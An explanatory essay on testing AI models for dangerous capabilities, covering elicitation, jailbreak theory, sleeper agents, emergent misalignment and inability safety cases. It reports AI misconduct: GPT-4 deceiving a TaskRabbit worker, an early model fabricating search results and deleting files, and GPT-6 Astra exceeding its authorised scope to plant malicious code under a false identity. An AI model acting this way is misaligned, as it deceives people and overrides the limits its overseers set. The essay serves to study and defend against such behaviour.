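# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities when training cannot guarantee safe behaviour

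## What a dangerous-capability test is and why developers turned to it

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Testers try hard to make the model succeed. If it still fails, they count that as evidence of safety, because a model that could not cause the harm even under a criminal's full control does not need to be well behaved. Since 2023, developers and governments have relied on these tests when deciding whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. They turned to testing what models can do because they had no reliable way to determine how a model will behave.

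### How a model acquires abilities and refusals

The models are mostly language models, which take in text and generate more of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in March 2023, describes the usual training in two stages. In the first, the developer has the model predict the next word in a vast amount of internet text and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. It is hard to predict the next line of a computer program or a chemistry textbook without some grasp of the subject, so the model picks up skills that no engineer deliberately gave it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) concludes that developers therefore do not know what a system will be able to do until they test it, and sometimes still do not know afterwards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called predicting a new model's abilities "a fun guessing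 game".

The second stage, fine-tuning, shapes how the model responds. People rate its outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the kind of output they prefer. Developers use this stage to make the model useful and to train it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4 to decline direct requests for illicit advice. Developers can also add protections outside the model: filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. These protections and refusal training are all called safeguards.

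OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to follow instructions, with the launch version, which had further training to be harmless. The early version gave more help with finding illegal goods for sale and planning attacks. The launch version was much safer in most cases, but OpenAI called its protections limited and, in places, brittle. A model that has learned to decline a question may still be able to answer it, and a user may get the answer by wording the request cleverly enough.

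A model's capability is what it can do when someone makes it try, and its propensity is how likely it is to do something it can do. A locksmith, for example, can open most of the front doors on his street but normally opens only his own. Refusal training changes a model's propensity but leaves its capability largely unchanged.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, to find out whether a model could do extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, to find out whether it would tend to. The paper was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and a number of universities and institutes. They expected alignment evaluations to be harder to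 build, because a tester has to show that the model behaves well across an enormous range of situations, most of which nobody can stage. For example, an AI agent's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

Shevlane and colleagues also gave a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its training has failed to make it behave as intended. The first assessment therefore considers only what the model could do, not its propensity to do it.

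### One test from start to finish

Testers who are worried about network intrusion define the harm before they write any code. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton's recruiting post for the group that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, lists the questions: what would it mean for a model to be dangerous in this area, how could it cause a catastrophe, and what abilities would it need? A usable answer is specific, such as a criminal gang of middling skill using a model to break into the networks of a hundred hospitals and lock their records for ransom. Such an attack would require the abilities that Shevlane and colleagues include in their description of cyber-offence: finding flaws in software, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading the people and programs that look for intruders.

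Next the testers choose which steps to test. Beth Barnes, who led the team that tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, explains the method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 magazine interview. Her team worked out the easiest route to the disaster and then isolated the hardest steps on it. A model that fails at an indispensable step fails at the whole task unless the criminals can do that step themselves, so the description of the harm has to include how skilled they are.

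Testers can't try this on real hospitals, so they build a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in for the dangerous one. They might set up a dozen virtual computers as a small office network, leave a known flaw in one of them and put a file on the innermost machine. The model starts outside the network and is told to fetch the file. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, or how far along the route the model gets.

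*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a study from Barnes's team, tested something close to the first stage of such an attack. One of its 12 tasks was to obtain a particular university student's login details with a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password. The student had consented. The testers supplied an email account and a debit card, intercepted whatever the agent sent, and replied as the student.

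According to Barnes, most of the work goes into elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers wrap it in a program called scaffolding. The scaffolding shows the model its goal and a list of permitted actions, reads the action the model writes, carries it out on a real or virtual computer, adds the outcome to the model's input and prompts it for the next action. A model in such a loop is called an agent. The testers watch where an attempt fails, change something and run it again.

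Some of the changes that Barnes describes from the GPT-4 tests were quite crude. The model had no good way of using the web, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where its output directed. The testers assumed that somebody would soon build a proper browsing tool, and by the time of the interview somebody had. In other runs, a person picked the most promising of several next steps the model had generated, or corrected a fact it had invented to see whether the attempt would then succeed or run into a deeper fault. This help gave the tests a margin of error, since a verdict of "too weak" is of little use if it depends on one defect that a hobbyist could repair the following month. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accordingly says that tests for misuse require testers who are better than the attackers at finding what a model can do.

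Refusals get in the way of these tests, and the cleanest remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Kinniment and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude that did refuse, so a person overwrote each refusal, changing "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model continued from there. One phishing run needed ten such corrections, about 6% of the agent's actions. In that run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the target, then wrote a fluent, personalised email based on that research. The four agents (three built on GPT-4, one on Claude) completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks.

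The last step is to infer the risk from the score. Kinniment and colleagues feared an AI system that could make money, use it to get computing power, and install copies of itself without human help. They deliberately chose tasks easier than that, reasoning that a system capable of it under messy real conditions would solve most or all of the 12 tasks. Their agents solved far fewer, so they judged the agents far from having this ability. The hospital test would work the same way. Its practice network contains a planted flaw and has no security staff watching, so a model that cannot get through it is very unlikely to get through a defended one. A pass would be harder to interpret, because the test is easier than the crime and a model that passes might still be unable to commit it.

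The inference mainly assumes that the testers got the model's best performance and that they thought of the right route to harm. Kinniment and colleagues did not claim to have got the best performance. Their results describe four particular agents and do not show the limit of what others could build from the same models. They expected that fine-tuning, even for another purpose, could produce substantially more competent agents. They also did not think the tests gave good assurance about a next generation trained with, say, a hundred times the effective computing power, unless somebody also tested that generation partway through training.

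### Why testers switch refusals and filters off

Testers use a model in this stripped condition, which ordinary users never get, partly because refusals make scores hard to interpret. A model that declines to attack the practice network scores zero, and so does a model that does not know how. If testers cannot tell the two apart, the zero is useless as evidence of inability.

The other reason to test a model without safeguards is that its refusals can be bypassed or removed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways this can happen. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Some developers sell access to fine-tuning, which customers can use to train the refusals away. Thieves or insiders may take the model's weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight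 model. A test without safeguards estimates what an adversary could do with the model in any of these cases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, calls such tests "maximal capability evaluations".

Developers often train a model for usefulness and refusal at the same time, which leaves no earlier version without refusals, so a helpful-only version has to be made specially for testing. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in March 2025 and found that practice was loose. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without stating how often it still refused. Meta reported cyber tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused requests. Google's reports on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards in place. The best of the reports was OpenAI's on its o1 model, which compared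 versions with and without safeguards. A low score from a model that was still refusing may understate what the model can do, and readers can't tell this from the published number alone.

Bowen and colleagues want developers to test both with and without safeguards, and they set out what each combination of results would justify.

| | Model refuses reliably | Model refuses weakly |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capability** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may still be safe, but safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
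| **Tests find a dangerous capability** | Restricted access through the developer's own servers may be safe; open weights are not | No release in any form until safeguards improve |

If testers find no dangerous capability (the upper row), refusals hardly matter to the decision at hand, though they matter for the next model. If testers do find one (the lower row), the decision depends on refusals, the other safeguards, and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do, so a finding of "no dangerous capability" depends on the search as well as on the model.

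### Where the practice came from

Barnes's team began inside the Alignment Research Center and was working on such tests by the summer of 2022. OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 before releasing it, and the team tested whether the model could replicate on its own and gather resources. In the best-known episode, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it sought help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

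OpenAI's system card gave the team's overall conclusion that the model was probably not yet able to replicate autonomously. That level of confidence was about right, because the team could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version that OpenAI released. The team took the name METR in December 2023 and is now a separate nonprofit.

Developers' concern is what models will do, but Barnes (2023), in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk from early that year, explained why testing starts with what they can do. Her team had been trying to get an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, through the steps of replicating itself. "The only reason we feel safe is because the model's not actually able to," she told the audience. The model failed because it made mistakes, not because it refused. In one attempt it searched a file, got a blank result and then wrote a summary of matches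 that did not exist. In others it deleted the files on the server it was running on.

In the June magazine interview, Barnes added that refusals would not have reassured her much even if they had been the obstacle. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts the public will try after release. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and give whatever answers would get it approved. Testing ability helps somewhat with this second problem too, because testers can check whether a model reasons well enough to deceive them in this way, and in 2023 they could often rule that out. Barnes did not expect this to last. She expected the safety of later models to depend on their refusing to do things they could do, and she thought the questions would then become much harder.

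Since 2022, the team had been considering a way to give test results consequences, which was to agree in advance on a level of ability and on what a developer must do if a model reaches it. METR describes its contribution as a prototype for scaling safeguards to measured capability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both took the form "if the model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", where X is a capability threshold. In the hospital case, X might be the ability to break into a defended network without expert help, and Y might be filters on cyber requests and much stronger protection of the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA, and finds capability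 thresholds in most of them, though companies have revised their policies since the first ones appeared. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, the head of METR's policy team said that a common answer to what the tests are for is that they trigger information-security requirements.

Part of the attraction was political. Barnes pointed out in her talk that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still make the same conditional promise. A developer who doubts that its models will ever reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to act if they do. If competitors make the same promise, each has less reason to cut corners for fear of falling behind.

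Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker that backed Barnes's team in 2023, summed up the approach in a line that the charity Giving What We Can reproduces: test whether models can do extremely dangerous things and, if they can, "require strong guarantees that they won't". But developers had taken up the tests because nobody could give that guarantee. They need it only once a model crosses the threshold, provided the tests are right about what models below it cannot do. Evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous may therefore replace a guarantee that it will not, but how far depends partly on why the guarantee is so hard to obtain by training.

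## Why training does not guarantee that a model will refrain

Refusal training makes harmful outputs less likely but does not rule them out, and nobody can rate the model's response to every prompt users will send. The resulting model rarely misbehaves in situations like those in its training, but the developer does not know how rarely, or what the model will do in other situations.

### A proof about rare behaviour

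Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, making a bad behaviour very rare gives little protection against a user who is trying to bring it out.

They start by scoring sentences. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and a model's score is the average over the sentences it would generate. They then describe the model, P, as a blend of two sources of text:

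P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₊ is a well-behaved source, P₋ is a badly behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ in the mixture before any prompt. Treating a model as a mixture of the two is plausible because it learns from many kinds of writer, polite and abusive, and can imitate any of them. Safety training makes α small.

A language model continues a text in the manner it began, so a prompt that reads like the bad source makes that source more likely to supply the next sentence. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against the bad source, and each sentence of the prompt is a hundred times likelier to come from the bad source than from the good one. After one sentence the odds against are ten thousand to one, after two they are a hundred to one, and after three they are even. After four they are a hundred to one in favour. The model now behaves almost as badly as P₋, although its weights have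 not changed.

Wolf and colleagues call the speed of this shift β. It is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per sentence, which in the example is log 100, or about 4.6. They also assume that the bad source is bad through and through, so that whatever text comes first, its average score is no higher than some negative number γ. They prove that some prompt will then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε, however small. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

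(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

Because α enters the sum in the brackets only through its logarithm, training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only log 1000, about 6.9, to that sum. If β is 5, the attacker needs fewer than two extra sentences.

Some common precautions also lengthen the prompt needed to make the model misbehave, but only by a finite amount. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds log n to the expression in brackets. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the necessary prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as well-behaved text and shift the odds back towards good behaviour, so the user has to write more.

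Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model that Meta had already trained to behave well. Nobody can extract a "bad source" from a real model, so they fine-tuned a second copy to be disagreeable and used it to write the prompts. The chat model began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, close to the length they had calculated from their fitted values. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to prompt.

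How far the theorem applies to real systems depends on its assumptions. It requires α to be above zero, so it would not apply if training removed the bad source completely. It also requires that the model can be divided into two sources that stay distinguishable as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues present this as one workable way to model language models, not as an established fact about them. Their method for constructing the prompt uses text from the bad source, which they could approximate because Llama's weights are public. Someone attacking a closed model has to find a prompt another way.

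The theorem also covers only the model itself, not a filter that blocks the prompt. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. The score measures how bad a sentence is, not how competent it is, so a model could score badly for agreeing to help with a weapon even if it got the chemistry wrong.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different limit. Many training methods reward good behaviour while penalising the model for drifting far from its original version. The paper calculates the most reward any method could obtain for a given amount of drift, and finds that generating several answers and keeping the best one comes close to that maximum. The limit concerns average behaviour, so even a method that reached it could still allow rare failures.

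### Behaviour that survives training, or spreads through it

Wolf and colleagues considered an attacker who uses prompts. Other researchers have found that training can leave bad behaviour in place or create more of it, even without an attacker.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved normally until they saw a specific, often innocuous cue, and then pursued a harmful objective. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its cue more exactly, so that it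 appeared well behaved in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

Hubinger's team planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. It does matter for how a developer should interpret a good test result after safety training, because the model may have lost the behaviour or the testers may not have found the cue that triggers it.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which have nothing to do with code. They had not trained the model to misbehave in this broad way, and researchers now call the effect emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical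 advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. In one case the fine-tuning used a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that can change a model's weights.

A model in this condition can still refuse direct harmful requests, so a developer who checked only its refusals after fine-tuning might find nothing wrong.

The spread of misalignment is also hard to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad yet uneven across test questions. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider misalignment, but found no strong example. A model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted its scores afterwards, so developers may eventually be able to anticipate some of the spread. For now, training a model on one task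 can change its behaviour on others that nobody thought to test.

### An attack that nobody requested

Those experiments used models that researchers had altered to demonstrate a point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for unrequested behaviour in a commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into outside software that its target uses.

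AISI gave the model a difficult security exercise with a list of networks it was allowed to attack. Most runs opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The summary suggested next steps but did not mention a supply-chain attack. Other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated all the computers, websites and people. AISI used 100 such scenarios and ran each five times, with up to 200 turns per run. It switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, to see what the model itself would do.

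Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra went as far as delivering malicious code in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. In a typical case, Astra noticed that the target seemed to use an open-source project and proposed getting in through it. It looked up the project's maintainer, wrote the malicious code, created a false identity and submitted the code with a misleading description. Sometimes it sent harmless contributions first.

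AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often produced this behaviour in early testing. In 82% of those runs, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of the runs it treated this as approval. In some of these, it had already noted in its written reasoning that the reply was automated. In other runs, it reasoned that the attack would be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that it had no other option left.

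When the testers made the instruction clearer by adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number of runs with attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The agent still ignored this explicit limit in about one in twelve runs in these scenarios.

AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, drawing on real incidents in which models had attacked outside projects during tests, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what Astra does in ordinary use. But some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. The main doubt is whether Astra recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning.

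By contrast, OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that, in its own tests, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because a propensity is a rate over some set of situations. A model that behaves better across OpenAI's set may behave worse in a hard exercise where the internet appears to be open and the model has tried every permitted route. This is why Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the harder kind to build.

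### What clean results and low failure rates amount to

More testing helps, but showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of tests. Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and it declines every one. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a billion such requests would produce a million failures. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion requests without a single failure.

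If the theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies, these small rates matter because an attacker needs only a few sentences to bring out the bad behaviour. For the behaviours they studied in Llama models, they put log 1/α between 18 and 30, which means that α, the initial share of the bad source, is between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even at the largest of these shares, a tester who sampled the model's outputs would need about 200 million clean ones to rule out the bad source with 95% confidence.

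The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the model will get in use. Attackers search for requests the model will comply with, so a bound calculated from ordinary requests does not apply to theirs.

Testers who deliberately attack current models do find failures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to break them, publishes results for each new release. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. The table below shows those figures for three models released in November 2026, along with the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts if the attempts were independent.

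| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts (calculated) | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

An attacker who asks GPT-6.2 Astra for help with chemical weapons has a 0.986 chance of failing on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 all fail is 0.986^50, or about 0.49, so the attacker has a roughly even chance of getting past the safeguards at least once. The answer might still be wrong, or useless to somebody without a laboratory.

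Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the calculated chance of success can be too high or too low. If 1.4% of approaches work every time and the rest never do, someone who sends 50 versions of the same approach still has a 1.4% chance, because the attempts succeed or fail together. An attacker who learns from each refusal, or copies an approach that somebody else has already found, will have a higher chance than calculated. A developer who notices the first few attempts can close the account before the fiftieth. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

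In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had the same independent chance of success, almost anybody who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any success. Many of the others may have given up after a handful of messages. Skill and the choice of model probably matter a great deal too, since the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. The 50-attempt figures may therefore be too low for a determined expert and too high for a casual user.

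### How much safeguards have improved

These failure rates would have been much worse a few years ago. AISI's red-teamers, the staff who play the attacker, time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and a later one, about a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

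Developers have achieved part of this by layering safeguards. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers that look for abuse, and later reviews activity to find and disrupt attackers. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as well as its text. OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. The evidence for this comes largely from the company's own testing.

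Using several safeguards helps even if each one sometimes fails. If one request in a hundred gets past the model's refusals and one in a hundred gets past the filter, only one in ten thousand gets past both, provided the failures are unrelated. They may be related, because a well-disguised request may get past both.

Several hours of expert work will deter a bored teenager and perhaps most criminals. A government or a well-funded group can easily spare that time, and can reuse a universal jailbreak until the developer discovers and blocks it. Attacks may also come to need less expert time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The improvement makes attacks slower and more difficult, but I would not call it a guarantee, and neither AISI nor OpenAI does.

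### Keeping the knowledge out

Refusal training and filters are meant to keep a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but they do not remove that knowledge from the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed documents on risky biology from the data before training, so that an attacker would have less to recover.

The main concern is open-weight models, which attackers can retrain. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour without removing what it has learned underneath, and more fine-tuning can undo the change. Attackers could consistently undo existing protections against such tampering within several hundred training steps, and sometimes far fewer.

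The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two technical terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some with the filter and some without, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights).

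The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions, harmless in themselves, on subjects close to biological weapons. A test-taker could get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers. So the researchers discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge had not suffered.

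The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protections added after training. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text with no biology in it quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change the filtered models' scores on risky biology.

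This is much stronger resistance than refusal training offers, but the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is well within reach of a serious attacker. The experiment also doesn't show what a much longer attack would recover. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model that can search the web may find what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up a fact, but it is less convincing for a model that is good at combining and explaining what it finds.

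Circuit breaking did stop the models from using a passage in the prompt, so it and filtering each protect against some attacks that the other does not. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

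These models were small by 2026 standards, and the test measured factual knowledge, not the ability to help someone through a project. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on making a virus more transmissible and still have a useful assistant. But breaking into a network takes much the same knowledge as writing and defending software, so filtering out the ability to attack would also remove much of what customers pay for.

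Researchers have also tested filtering on open-weight models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, with more mixed results. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that later fine-tuning partly restored the missing abilities, and concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that harmful knowledge may remain in a filtered model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering in protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

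A developer who filters the training data still has to test what the model can do with search tools attached and after the kind of fine-tuning an attacker could afford.

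## The reasoning from "it cannot" to "it will not"

A short multiplication connects what a model can do with what it will do. For any particular harm, such as the ransom attack on a hundred hospitals,

P(harm) = P(able) × P(does it, given able)

P(able) is the probability that the model has the ability the harm requires. The risk is P(able) multiplied by the probability that a model with that ability causes the harm, either unprompted or because someone got it to help. This second probability is at most one, so the risk cannot exceed P(able). If a developer can show that P(able) is at most 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the model never refuses a request and every user is malicious.

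If a model cannot do something dangerous, the developer does not need to measure whether it would, which remains uncertain even after thousands of refusals in a row. A model without the knowledge needed to exploit a software flaw cannot help a user do so, however cleverly the user asks.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and inability is one of four ways they suggest of making one. They compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk yet (inability), if he is in jail (control) or if he is a man who does not steal (trustworthiness). The owner can also take the word of the head of a security firm that the diamond is safe, a role another AI system might one day fill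 (deference). Only the inability argument works without restraints, good character or someone else's assurance.

How small P(able) has to be depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period of use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a much stricter limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Both figures are illustrations, but a developer would need strong evidence from testing to show that a model meets either limit.

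### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument starts from one finding: the model failed the proxy tasks, even after testers fine-tuned it to do them. In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out, five premises lead from there to the conclusion that the model could not cause the harm:

- The testers have listed the ways in which somebody could use the model to cause it.
- A model that could carry out any of these would also pass the proxy tasks.
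- Fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
- The model will not become able later, while it is in use.
- The testers are about as good as the attackers at finding routes to harm.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to cyber-attacks and note at each step the "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

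Testers can keep the list of threats manageable by starting with those that are easiest to carry out. In one example, a technically minded person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and does it as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. If the model can't help with that, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. But governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the testers may not know which route is easiest.

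Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has seen, so Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for new attacks after release and taking the model offline if they appear. They concede that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond, that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may miss what people do with an open-weight model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, specialists in safety engineering and law, object that the template places evidence directly under this claim without arguing why the evidence is enough.

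The proxy tasks are sound only if a model that can't do them also can't do the real thing. *Declare and Justify* points out that this condition fails if there is an unexpected alternative route. For example, a model might be unable to exploit the planted flaw in the practice network, but the criminals could still use the model to write a phishing email, get a nurse's password and log in. A developer in a hurry to release also has a motive to choose tasks its model does badly, so Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the choice.

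Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best elicitation method available. Testers do the tasks themselves, then train the model on a record of what they did. If the model still fails, it very probably can't do the task the way the testers showed it. It might still succeed another way, or the testers may have had too few examples. Goemans and colleagues add that a government could own a private database of software flaws and use it to train the model on better examples than the testers have.

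A model that is harmless when tested can also become dangerous later. Users build better scaffolding, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. Some systems could also learn while in use. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out weapon-making steps it did not know before.

Testers have some advantages over attackers. They can use and fine-tune a helpful-only model, while the public gets monitored access to a version with safeguards. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that this advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights. An argument about what a model cannot do may therefore depend on how well the developer secures the weights. Testers also do not know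 how skilled they need to be to match attackers who work for a government, because that information is classified.

### How much a failed test lowers the probability

Success in these tests is much stronger evidence than failure. If the model fetches the file from the innermost machine of the practice network, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have used poor scaffolding, prompts or examples. Barnett and Thiergart say that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. In one case they cite, new scaffolding raised one model's score on a set of software flaws from 5% to 71%.

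If a model fails the test, that is still some evidence that it lacks the ability, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but they suggest that probabilities would be more realistic. Suppose experts think, before any testing, that there is a 30% chance the new model can carry out the attack. Suppose also that 80% of models with this ability pass the test, and that no model without it passes.

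Of 1,000 models in this position, about 300 would be able, and the test would catch 240 of them and miss 60. The other 700 would all fail the test, bringing the number of failing models to 760. Since 60 of those are able, a model that fails still has about an 8% chance of being able. If the test caught only half of the able models, it would miss 150 out of 850 failing models, and the chance would be about 18%.

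In general, if p is the probability before the test and c is the share of able models the test catches, the probability after a failure is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

| Probability before the test | Test catches 50% | Test catches 80% | Test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 18% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 8% |

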